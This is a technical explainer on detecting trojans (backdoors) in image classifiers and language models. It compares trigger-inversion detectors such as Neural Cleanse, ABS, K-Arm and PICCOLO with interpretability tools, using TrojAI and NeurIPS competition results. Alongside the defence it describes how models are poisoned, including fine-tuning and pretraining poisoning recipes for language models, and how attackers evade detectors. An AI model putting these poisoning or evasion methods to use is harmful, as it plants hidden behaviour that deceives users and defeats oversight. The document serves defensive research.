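# Why trigger inversion and weight-based classifiers outperform interpretability tools at trojan detection

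## What a trojan detector is asked to do

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a patch on a photograph, a colour filter over the whole picture or a phrase in a text. The class or text that the network then produces is called the target. Without the trigger, the network performs about as well as a clean network, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the trojan.

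Two kinds of detector have led the public competitions in finding trojans. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that acts like a trigger, and the result is used to judge whether the model is trojaned. A meta-classifier, trained on many clean and trojaned models, takes features of a whole model and estimates the probability that it is trojaned. Neither explains how the network works inside. Interpretability tools have a weaker record on planted trojans, although they seem suited to the task because they are meant to show a person which features or internal components produce a model's behaviour. No single benchmark has tested all these tools under the same conditions, so any comparison draws on experiments with different models and rules.

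### Planting a trojan

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker adds doctored examples to the training data, and ordinary training does the rest.

Take a network that recognises faces. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave the example of a trojan that identifies any face as Bill Gates if a specific symbol is present. To plant it, an attacker copies some training photographs of many different people, pastes the symbol onto each copy, changes each copy's label to "Bill Gates" and mixes the copies in with the untouched photographs. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what the network then minimises as a sum of two parts:

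Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), t)

Here L is the usual training loss and f(x) is the network's output. The first sum runs over clean examples x with their correct labels y, and the second over poisoned examples x̃ with the target label t. The faces in the poisoned examples have only the symbol in common, so the network can most easily reduce the second sum by learning to output t whenever the symbol appears. Minimizing the first sum keeps the network accurate on clean examples. The attack doesn't require any change to the training code.

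The same attack works on text. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used "James Bond" as the trigger. They inserted the phrase into negative sentences, labelled the sentences positive and added between 20 and 400 of them to the data used to fine-tune language models. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, from thirteen tasks absent from the training data. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all of these texts as positive, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. As few as 100 poisoned examples produced a consistent effect.

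Even a careful developer probably couldn't rule out a trojan by checking the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). Every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Poisoned text also doesn't have to contain the trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) gives the example "J flows brilliant is great", a training sentence meant to make a model treat "James Bond" as positive.

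People who download or buy a finished model often never see its training data. The competitions assume this situation, so their detectors inspect models rather than datasets.

For an attack to work, the trojaned model must stay accurate on clean inputs, or the user will reject it. It must also have a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Guo and colleagues measure this rate only on inputs from outside the target class, because even a model without a trojan should classify target-class inputs as the target.

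### Universal and class-specific triggers

The symbol in the Bill Gates example is a universal trigger, because it works on any face. A class-specific trigger works only on inputs from one class. In *BadNets*, one of the first demonstrations of trojans in neural networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a traffic-sign detector so that it classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. It did so for more than 90% of the stop signs in their tests. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

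To make a trigger class-specific, the attacker also pastes the patch onto pictures from other classes and leaves their labels correct. The network then has to learn the combination of stop sign and patch, because the patch alone doesn't predict the label.

With ten classes, a universal trigger has ten possible targets, while a class-specific trigger has ninety possible pairs of source and target. Gu and colleagues planted all ninety in a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. A search that pastes a candidate patch onto pictures of every class and checks whether the network gives them all the same label can miss a class-specific trojan.

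Attackers can add further conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that work only in one part of the image or only in one colour. It also describes models that contain up to four triggers, and triggers that tint the whole picture like an Instagram filter, which leaves no patch to locate.

### The two competitions

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 23 January 2026, is the final report of TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, and released them in rounds. Image classifiers came first, in June 2020. Text models followed in 2021, and later rounds covered object detection, reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and error, here mostly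 in simple grid worlds), malware detection and finally large language models of up to 9 billion parameters. The programme originally aimed to detect trojans, and the two main strategies became trigger inversion and weight analysis (detection from a model's parameters, without running it). An extension in 2022 added the aim of removing trojans.

NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, required each team to submit a program that takes one model file and returns the probability that the model is poisoned. In the early rounds, the program also received a few clean example inputs for each class. It never received an input with the trigger. It ran on a machine without network access and was tested on models the team had never seen. If it returned no probability for a model, NIST entered 0.5.

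Teams received labelled training models to build their detectors on. The first image round supplied 1,000 of them, along with 100 test models and another 100 held back to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test set. The language-model round of April 2024 supplied only 12 for training and 12 for testing, partly because of cost. Reese and colleagues also cut the training sets on purpose, in some rounds to one clean and one poisoned model, because a real user is unlikely to have a thousand labelled models.

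The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, was smaller and more uniform. It used only image classifiers, trained on four standard datasets of digits, objects and traffic signs (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). All the triggers were universal, and each was either a patch or a faint pattern blended over the whole image. The organisers made the trojans harder to find than usual by fine-tuning clean networks under a penalty that kept the trojaned networks similar to clean ones.

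What makes this competition so useful here is that it split the problem up:

1. In the detection track, teams said which networks were trojaned. There were 3,000 networks, divided equally between training, validation and test.
2. In the target prediction track, every network was trojaned and teams named the target class.
3. In the trigger synthesis track, every network again was trojaned and teams marked where the patch sat and what shape it had.

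Another track had teams build trojans that evade detectors. The organisers used one of the best methods to train 1,000 new networks for a final detection round.

### How the competitions keep score

The main measure for detection is ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

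Suppose a detector scores two clean models at 0.2 and 0.6, and two trojaned models at 0.5 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned model scores higher in every pair except the one that matches 0.5 with 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would still give 0.75. Cross-entropy, which TrojAI used at first, also penalises misplaced confidence. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.99 probability of being trojaned incurs a loss of 4.6 on that model, compared with 0.9 for a detector that gives it 0.6. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent so much effort calibrating their probabilities and clipping them away from 0 and 1 that the programme switched to ROC-AUC.

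These scores are easy to misread for two reasons. First, some test sets are small. If half of the 12 test models in the 2024 language-model round were trojaned, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and a single pair in the wrong order changes the score by almost 0.03. Second, about half the models in both competitions are trojaned, and the share is presumably far lower anywhere else. If a detector catches 95% of trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, 95% of its alarms are correct on a half-trojaned test set. In a repository where one model in a thousand is trojaned, about 98% of its alarms are false, even though its ROC-AUC is the same.

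NIST also warns that a leaderboard score holds only for the dataset behind it, and does not show the general quality of a detector.

### Four different questions

A person who suspects a model could want to know any of the following:

1. Is there a trojan?
2. What is its target?
3. What is its trigger?
4. How does the network implement it?

Answering the first question is detection. Diagnosis answers the other three: what the trigger is, what it does and where in the model it acts. The 2022 results suggest that a tool can do well on one of these questions without doing well on the rest.

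The best team in the detection track reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9998, and the best in target prediction named the right class for 98.6% of networks. In trigger synthesis, the best score was an intersection over union of 28.4%, which is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover together. This measure is harsh, since a box of the right size that covers half of the true patch scores only 33%. Even so, the top teams had only a rough idea of where the trigger was, though they could tell almost without error whether a network had a trojan and which class it targeted. Teams had to predict only the patch's location and shape, not its pattern.

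It can also be unclear whether a network contains a trojan at all. A badly trained network may consistently confuse two classes, and a clean network may have a natural trigger, an input feature that acts like a trigger although nobody tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and robust to small adversarial changes in the input, but they admit that this only partly worked. Their aim was to make detectors find planted behaviour rather than ordinary error.

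Neither competition scored how the network implements its trojan. Gu and colleagues had partly explained this for their traffic-sign network in 2017. They found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual patterns) that were active if and only if the trigger was present. To check that these neurons mattered, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by ten, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Compared with retraining alone, this lowered accuracy on triggered images from 61.6% to 49.7%, and on clean images from 74.9% to 71.3%. But they needed the trigger to make this diagnosis, because they found the neurons by comparing activations on clean and triggered images. A detector in a competition has no triggered images to compare.

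### What interpretability tools offer

The same problem affects several of the tools that researchers have tried on trojans.

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, a good map highlights the sticker. A map can therefore show what the trigger is, but only if someone already has a triggered image.

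Feature synthesis generates inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron or output, so that a person can see what that part of the network responds to. In a trojaned network, it can be used to look for the trigger. It is very similar to trigger inversion because both optimise an input. The main difference is that a person inspects the synthesised image and tries to recognise something in it, whereas an inversion-based detector computes a score.

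A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. If one of those features is active only on triggered inputs, it shows where the trojan is in the network, which is part of how the network implements the trojan. If a person can also tell what the feature represents, it may reveal the trigger.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations, for instance to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. A successful probe shows that a layer carries this information but not whether the network uses it, so it is only limited evidence of how the network implements the trojan. A probe can also flag suspicious inputs while the model is running, which is useful but is a different task from judging a model before deployment.

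None of these tools by itself returns the single number TrojAI required, the probability that a model contains a trojan. Someone has to derive it from the maps, pictures or features, either by inspecting them or by training another classifier on them. The rules allowed this. When NIST had teams declare their type of technique, the list included "Attribution Analysis" along with weight analysis and trigger inversion.

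## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Someone who has only a network and a few clean photographs doesn't know which class a trojan would target, so trigger inversion tries every class. For each one, it searches for the smallest change to the photographs that makes the network output that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target of a trojan.

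### How Neural Cleanse searches

Most later detectors of this kind start from Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. They represent a trigger by two arrays. The pattern d is a full-size image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the photograph at that point. Adding the trigger to a photograph x gives

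(1 − m)·x + m·d

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. If m is 0, the pixel keeps its original colour. If m is 1, the pattern replaces it, and if m is 0.3, the result is 70% photograph and 30% pattern. A real sticker needs only zeros and ones. The values in between are there because the search works by gradient descent, which has to adjust the mask in small steps.

For a candidate target class t, the program then looks for the m and d that minimise

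Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over the clean photographs. As before, L is the classification loss and f(x) is the network's output, so the first term is small when the network classifies the altered photographs as t. The second term penalises the size of the mask, |m|, which is its L1 norm (here, the sum of its values). A mask that fully covers a 4×4 square has size 16.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too high, the program returns a tiny trigger that doesn't work, and if it is too low, the program can cover most of the photograph with something that looks like class t, which works on any network and so doesn't show whether this one has a trojan. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the photographs still change class.

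The program adjusts m and d using the same procedure that trains a network, but keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, it runs the altered photographs through the network, computes how the loss would change with each value in m and d, and moves those values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A trojan's target class should need a smaller mask than other classes because the attacker's own trigger is one solution to the search for that class. The smallest mask that works therefore can't be larger than the trigger. If the attacker used a 4×4 white square, some mask of size 16 or less must work about as well. No such limit exists for the other classes, which can be reached only with masks that imitate their ordinary features. The argument applies to the smallest mask that exists, which gradient descent doesn't always find.

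### From mask sizes to a verdict

The search produces one mask for each class, and the detector must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares it with the other masks from the same network. Take a network with ten classes whose masks have these sizes:

95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 110, 97, 103, 101, 20

The median mask size is 100.5. The distances from the median range from 0.5 to 80.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. For the class with a mask of size 20, the index is 80.5 / 4.45, or about 18.

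Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They don't flag the class at 110, even though its index is 2.1, because a large mask means that the class is unusually hard to reach. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) uses the index of the smallest mask as the score for the whole network.

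Medians work well here because a single extreme value hardly changes them. The ordinary standard deviation of the ten sizes is about 25, mostly because of the suspicious class's size of 20, so that class lies only three standard deviations below the mean.

The method fails if too many classes are targets. If five of the ten masks had size 20 and five had size 100, the median would be 60, every mask would be 40 away from it, and every class would have an index of 0.67. Wang and colleagues found this problem in a traffic-sign network with 43 classes. Once more than eight classes had their own trojans, the index could hardly distinguish them from the clean classes. Every target class still had a smaller mask than every clean class, and the reconstructions looked like the real triggers, so a person could have spotted the trojans by looking at the masks.

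Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms when a network has many classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or about 29 people in a face-recognition network with 1,283. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in the trojaned version of such a network, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other people. It flagged nobody in the clean version, so chance alone doesn't explain the false alarms.

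In the original tests, all six trojaned networks scored above 3 on the index, and their six clean counterparts scored below 2. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each network had one target class, and in four of the six the trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square in the traffic-sign network, detection failed beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, because the target's mask was no longer smaller than the other classes' masks. In the face-recognition network, which had 1,283 classes, they still detected triggers covering 39% of the picture. They attribute this to the number of classes, since clean classes need larger masks when a network has more classes.

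### What the search brings back

A successful search doesn't necessarily recover the attacker's trigger. In the four networks whose triggers were small white squares, the reconstruction appeared in the right place, but often with pixels missing or in other colours. In the network trained on celebrity faces, the real trigger had size 576 and the reconstruction only 171.

The other two networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. For one, the original trigger was a square of size 3,481 in the bottom right corner. Neural Cleanse returned a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture. The pattern looked nothing like the square, but both activated the backdoor almost every time.

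The difference between the reconstructed trigger and the original matters when someone tries to remove the trojan. Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. With 30% of the layer's neurons off, the reconstruction worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the attacker's square still worked on 87.3%. Someone who tested the repair with only the reconstruction would have thought the network was nearly safe. Retraining the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger cut the original square's success rate to 3.7%.

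Trigger inversion sometimes finds a pattern that has nothing to do with the trojan. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trojaned a network so that a yellow rectangle made it classify any picture as an airplane. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a pattern that resembled a wing. When the candidate target was the deer class, it returned something like an antler. Pasting a wing onto a picture does push the network towards "airplane", so the wing is a reasonable solution, but it is a local minimum, which no small adjustment improves although a better solution exists elsewhere.

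*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports the same kind of failure, including a reconstruction that resembles an airplane. It also describes triggers that work almost perfectly for unpoisoned classes. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a trojan, and a detector must also use the size or form of the reconstruction, or how the network processes it. *Pick your Poison* also proposes comparing the reconstructed trigger's effect before and after repairing the network.

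### TABOR: penalties for implausible triggers

One way to deal with wings and antlers is to make them more expensive for the search. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained one clean and one trojaned traffic-sign classifier, ran the basic search on both and examined the wrong answers. Some of the false triggers were scattered across the picture. Others were far too large, or had a plausible size and shape but covered the sign itself. Even correct reconstructions tended to spread beyond the real trigger. TABOR adds a penalty for each fault:

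- **Size.** The program penalises large values in the mask and any colour in the pattern outside it.
- **Scatter.** It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which are small for a compact patch and large for isolated dots.
- **Covering the object.** It blanks out the masked area and checks whether the network still recognises the original sign. If it doesn't, the false trigger was probably hiding the sign.
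- **Excess.** It shows the network the trigger alone, without the photograph. If the trigger really drives the classification, the network should still output the target.

The last penalty uses an idea from attribution methods, which are used to find the smallest part of an input that accounts for the output. It is an early example of an interpretability idea that works as part of a search, without a person inspecting the result.

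TABOR also scores triggers on more than mask size. The score combines size and scatter with three measures of the network's behavior: how often the trigger works on a photograph, how often it works alone, and how often the network recovers the right class when the trigger is cut out. TABOR then applies the median-based outlier test to this score.

These penalties reflect assumptions about the attacker. Guo, Wang and colleagues consider only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the picture, because a patch in the middle might hide something important. The *BadNets* experiment doesn't fit the assumption about placement, since its triggers included a yellow square stuck on a stop sign.

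### ABS: starting from a neuron

Wang and colleagues considered searching for anomalies inside the network but decided against it because interpreting internal activations was still an unsolved problem. Liu and colleagues found a way to use the activations without interpreting them. Their detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), is named after experiments that apply current to a brain region and observe what happens.

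ABS is based on Liu and colleagues' guess that a poisoned network represents the trigger in one or a few neurons, and outputs the target label whenever the activation of such a neuron is in a certain range, whatever else the image contains. The detector tests for this in four steps.

In its stimulation step, ABS runs a clean picture through the network and records the activations. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and computes the network's output for every class at each value. In the paper's illustration, raising a neuron from 20 to 70 lifts the output for one class from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the classification. Calculating the exact curves of output against activation took hours for a large network, so ABS samples points on each curve and adds more where it bends.

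Many neurons unrelated to a trojan also raise the output for some class, because that is how a network recognises things. ABS therefore uses two filters to choose candidate neurons. It scores each neuron for each class by the smallest increase across all the clean pictures, so a neuron that raises the output on only some pictures scores low. It then ranks neurons by the gap between their two highest class scores. This gap is small for a neuron that represents a feature shared by two classes, because it raises the output for both.

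The program synthesises a trigger for each of the top ten candidate neurons by searching for a mask and pattern that strongly activate the neuron, while penalising large masks and changes in the layer's other neurons. Activating one neuron without the others is usually hard in a clean network, because the pixels that activate it also affect its neighbours. Liu and colleagues expect this to be easier for a neuron that encodes a planted trigger.

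ABS synthesizes a trigger using 30% of the available images and adds it to the rest. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to the same class. ABS decides whether the network is trojaned by checking whether this score is an outlier compared with the scores for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the network.

ABS can work with a single picture per class, because a universal trojan should be detectable from any starting picture. The 2019 tests covered 177 trojaned and 144 clean models. For the trojaned models, the reconstructed triggers nearly always worked on at least 90% of the pictures, and the lowest figure was 77%. Clean models scored as high as 80%, and some of the high-scoring ones had "triggers" that looked like deer antlers. The overlap matters less than it seems because the two groups came from different datasets, but it does show that one threshold can't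 work for every network.

The paper's results for ABS and Neural Cleanse are hard to compare directly because they measure different things. The ABS figures, between 95% and 100%, are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, while the Neural Cleanse figures are shares of models detected. On most groups of image classifiers, Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 78% of pixel-based trojans when it had the full training set, and a third or fewer when it had one picture per class. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the picture, the size at which Neural Cleanse started to fail in a separate test on one type of network. In that test, it found every trigger up to 4% and none above 6%.

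ABS examines activations inside the network, as an interpretability tool might, but it uses them to decide where to search for a trigger. Its verdict depends on whether the resulting trigger works. It outputs a score, a candidate trigger and the position of a neuron. The position partly shows where the trojan acts, and Neural Cleanse offers nothing similar at this stage. But ABS doesn't explain how earlier layers recognise the trigger or how later layers turn the neuron's activation into a class. The neuron isn't unique either. Liu and colleagues found between two and eight such neurons in a typical trojaned network, and any of them could lead to a working trigger.

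Liu and colleagues trained networks with extra penalties designed to spread the trojan over many neurons. ABS still detected all of these networks, although it had to try the top 40 candidates instead of the top ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack could defeat the assumption that one neuron is enough.

### What happened in the TrojAI image rounds

The developers of these detectors had tested them mostly on networks they had trojaned themselves. TrojAI supplied thousands of models from somebody else, with varied architectures, class-specific triggers and a time limit. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, ran the older detectors and their own, K-Arm, on 3,231 labelled models from the first four image rounds. They left out models with Instagram-filter triggers, which some of the detectors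 could not handle. The ROC-AUC scores were as follows:

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Neural Cleanse, shortened | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| K-Arm | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

From the second round on, the 2019 detectors did little better than guessing. K-Arm's developers made this comparison, which is a reason for some caution, but several of them had also developed ABS and had no obvious motive to make it look bad. ABS did no better on NIST's hidden test models, where it scored 0.70 in the first round and between 0.48 and 0.56 in the next three.

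Speed was one cause. To find a class-specific trojan, Neural Cleanse has to test every pair of source and target classes. A model with 23 classes needs 529 searches, including the universal ones. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model in 15 hours. Teams had 24 hours to scan all the test models in each of the first two rounds, and 48 hours in each of the next two.

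Wang and colleagues had already proposed a shortcut, listed in the table as the shortened version. It runs a few steps for every class, keeps the classes with the smallest masks and drops the rest. On the network with 1,283 faces, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. On TrojAI models it often dropped the true target class, because that class's mask can start large and shrink later.

ABS had a similar problem with neurons. In one trojaned model from the first round, the neuron that carried the trojan ranked 134th among the candidates, so a search limited to the top ten missed it.

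Even with enough computing time to finish, Neural Cleanse optimises hard for every clean class as well, and often finds small masks for them. Many of these masks are natural triggers, such as a sign's central symbol. Shen and colleagues say that TABOR had the same weakness and raised a huge number of false alarms, despite the penalties intended to prevent them.

### K-Arm: deciding where to search next

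K-Arm uses the same mask-and-pattern search but allocates optimisation time differently. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, choosing between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In K-Arm, each "arm" is a possible target class, or a pair of source and target classes, and each play is a short burst of optimisation.

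The program first gives every arm two rounds. After that, it usually picks the arm with the best score, but 30% of the time it picks one at random so that arms that start slowly get another chance. The score combines how fast an arm's mask has been shrinking with how small the mask is now. The size term is 100,000 divided by the mask size, so it contributes 50 when the size is 2,000 and 500 when the size is 200. The rate of shrinking tends to dominate the score early in the search, and the size term tends to dominate later.

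Shen and colleagues tracked the true target in 400 trojaned models. After the first two rounds, its mask was the smallest in only 60% to 70% of them, which explains why permanently choosing a target at that point can select the wrong one. The share rose to about 90% with further rounds, but in the remaining models the true target never stood out.

K-Arm makes the method practical partly by screening out unlikely target classes before the search. It runs the clean pictures through the network and checks the outputs for every class, not only the top one. Poisoned training shows the network many ordinary pictures with the target label, so the target's output tends to be slightly high even without the trigger. K-Arm drops classes that don't show this pattern. For a universal trojan in a network with 1,000 classes, about 20 are left. An attacker can exploit this step by training the network to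 suppress these outputs. When Shen and colleagues did this, detection fell from 100% to 40% at one of the stronger settings, but the networks' accuracy also fell, from 80% to 65.5%.

The other addition is to run the search in both directions. A small change can turn either of two similar signs into the other, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. This check accounts for a large part of K-Arm's advantage, raising its ROC-AUC in rounds 2 to 4 from about 0.8 to about 0.9.

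On NIST's hidden test models, which included filter triggers, the Purdue team's K-Arm scored 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds in 2020 and 2021. It ranked first in two rounds and second in the other two. According to Reese and colleagues, it cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

K-Arm needs no training on labelled models, but Shen and colleagues used 40 of them to choose its detection limit. After they tried several values, they set K-Arm to classify a model as trojaned if the smallest mask is below 300. K-Arm applies this fixed limit instead of comparing classes with each other, so it avoids the trouble that Neural Cleanse has with many targets. But the limit has to suit the data, and they used 350 for networks trained on ImageNet.

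### TopoTrigger: several compact candidates

K-Arm still returns one best trigger for each arm. TopoTrigger, which a team at SRI International developed, runs the search several times on the same network and penalizes triggers similar to those it has already found. If the first run ends at a wing, the penalty pushes the next run toward a different trigger.

A further penalty favours triggers that form a single piece. TABOR's scatter penalty compares neighbouring pixels, so it can tolerate two smooth patches at opposite ends of the picture. TopoTrigger counts separate pieces directly, using persistent homology. As a threshold is lowered through the mask's values, regions above the threshold appear and merge. Persistent homology measures the range of thresholds over which each region stays separate, and TopoTrigger penalises regions that stay separate over a wide range.

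The search now yields many candidates, most of them false. To filter them, the team trained a neural network on triggers recovered from labelled clean and trojaned models. Its inputs describe each candidate's shape, colour and connectedness, and how well it changes the classification. Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods of the time on models from rounds 1 and 4. Accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models. Some of TopoTrigger's performance therefore comes from examples of planted triggers, which makes it a hybrid of trigger inversion and a meta-classifier.

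### Triggers that are not patches

All these searches assume that one mask and one pattern can describe the trigger for every photograph. An Instagram filter used as a trigger breaks this assumption because its change to each pixel depends on the pixel's original color. For example, it may turn a bright sky yellow and a dark road brown.

In ABS, Liu and colleagues handled simple filters by searching instead for a formula that computes each new pixel from the original value and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. The program optimises the weights in this formula and penalises changes that make the picture look very different. The search recovered working versions of two filters, Nashville and Gotham. Neural Cleanse detected a third or fewer of the models with these triggers, even with the full training set. ABS could not handle more complex transformations.

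FeatureRE moves the mask and pattern from the pixels to the activations. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods constrain only the input, for instance by limiting the trigger's size, and so miss triggers such as style changes. A filter may alter each photograph differently but still affect certain neurons in the same way.

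If a stands for the activations in one layer, FeatureRE searches for a mask m and a pattern p such that triggered pictures satisfy

m·a = m·p

The neurons that the mask selects must take the values in p, while the others can take any value. The activations that meet this condition form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible activations. ABS makes a similar assumption about a single neuron, and FeatureRE extends it to a group.

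A trigger must specify how to alter a picture, which a set of activations doesn't do, so *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* describes a joint search for the hyperplane and for a function that alters pictures. The program alternates between updating this function and updating the mask over the neurons. It limits the number of neurons in the mask and requires the altered pictures to produce nearly the same activations in those neurons. Like Neural Cleanse, it repeats the search for every possible target class. Reese and colleagues report that its detection accuracy is 93% across several datasets and types of attack.

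UNICORN also generalises the search, by learning a transformation of the picture into another representation together with the mask and pattern to apply there. A trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be a simple patch in such a representation, for example in the picture's frequencies. UNICORN also encourages the trigger to act on activations separate from those that carry the picture's ordinary content. In tests with eight kinds of attack, the triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of pictures on average. That figure measures how well the search reproduces the trojan's effect. It isn't a detection rate, and it doesn't show how often such a flexible search would find an equally effective trigger in a clean network.

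## Searching for triggers in language models

The image detectors adjust pixels in small steps. Text doesn't allow this, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so detectors for text classifiers had to find something continuous to adjust. For models that write whole answers, the most successful detector in TrojAI searched for the target instead of the trigger.

### Why words resist gradient search

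A text classifier splits a sentence into tokens and looks each one up in a table, which returns a list of numbers called an embedding. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The gradient shows how to change an embedding, but it can't pass back through the table lookup to show which token to choose.

One workaround is to optimise the embedding and then pick the nearest real word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes how this fails on a TrojAI sentiment classifier with the trigger "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the classification of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them. Real words occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, and training does little to determine how the network behaves elsewhere.

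Another approach, GBDA, searches over tokens. The trigger "immensity" consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA returned "im", "van" and "duty". These don't form a word, and they worked on only 70% of the sentences.

The trigger's length is also unknown. A search can start with a large image mask and shrink it smoothly, but it can only shorten a phrase by whole tokens. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help, because enough cheerful words will make even a clean sentiment classifier output "positive". A single word can have this effect too, like the wings and antlers that image detectors found. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent" and proposes excluding such words from the search.

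### PICCOLO: likely words and a sensitivity test

PICCOLO comes from the Purdue group behind ABS and K-Arm. It represents an unknown word by a vector x with one entry for each of 7,000 common words, and each entry is the probability that the unknown word is that one. Two matrix multiplications turn the vector into embeddings:

x · A · B

A lists the tokens in each word, and B holds the embedding of each token. If x gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" a probability of 0.4, multiplying x by A and B produces a weighted average of their embeddings. If x gives one word a probability of 1, the product is what the lookup table would return. Multiplication is smooth, so the gradient can reach x. Working with whole words also makes the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" rise together, and PICCOLO recovered "immensity".

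PICCOLO inserts two vectors of word probabilities into clean sentences and adjusts them to make the model output a candidate target label. It then takes the 10 or 20 most probable words from each vector and tests them singly and in pairs. If any word or pair makes the model output the target label for more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO classifies the model as trojaned.

This check often misses long triggers. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair of words from it worked. Three of the words worked together, but one of them, "commentator", ranked only 330th in the search, so finding all three by trial and error could have meant testing almost six million combinations.

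PICCOLO therefore has a second test, which measures whether the model is unusually sensitive to a likely trigger word even if that word alone doesn't change the output:

1. The program inserts the word into half of a set of sentences. It trains a linear classifier to recognise those sentences from the vector in which the model summarises each one. The classifier's weights, θ, show which dimensions of the summary record the word's presence.
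2. It varies each dimension of the summary and measures how much the output for the target label changes relative to the original label. This gives each dimension an importance, I.
3. It computes the score Σ θᵢIᵢ, which is high if the dimensions that record the word also drive the target label.

Poisoned training should produce a high score because it teaches the model to predict the label from the trigger's words. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, above the threshold of 170. The most likely trigger word in a clean model scored 119.

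The classifier in the first step is a linear probe, which normally needs triggered inputs. Here, the program can make its own from the candidate words that the search supplies.

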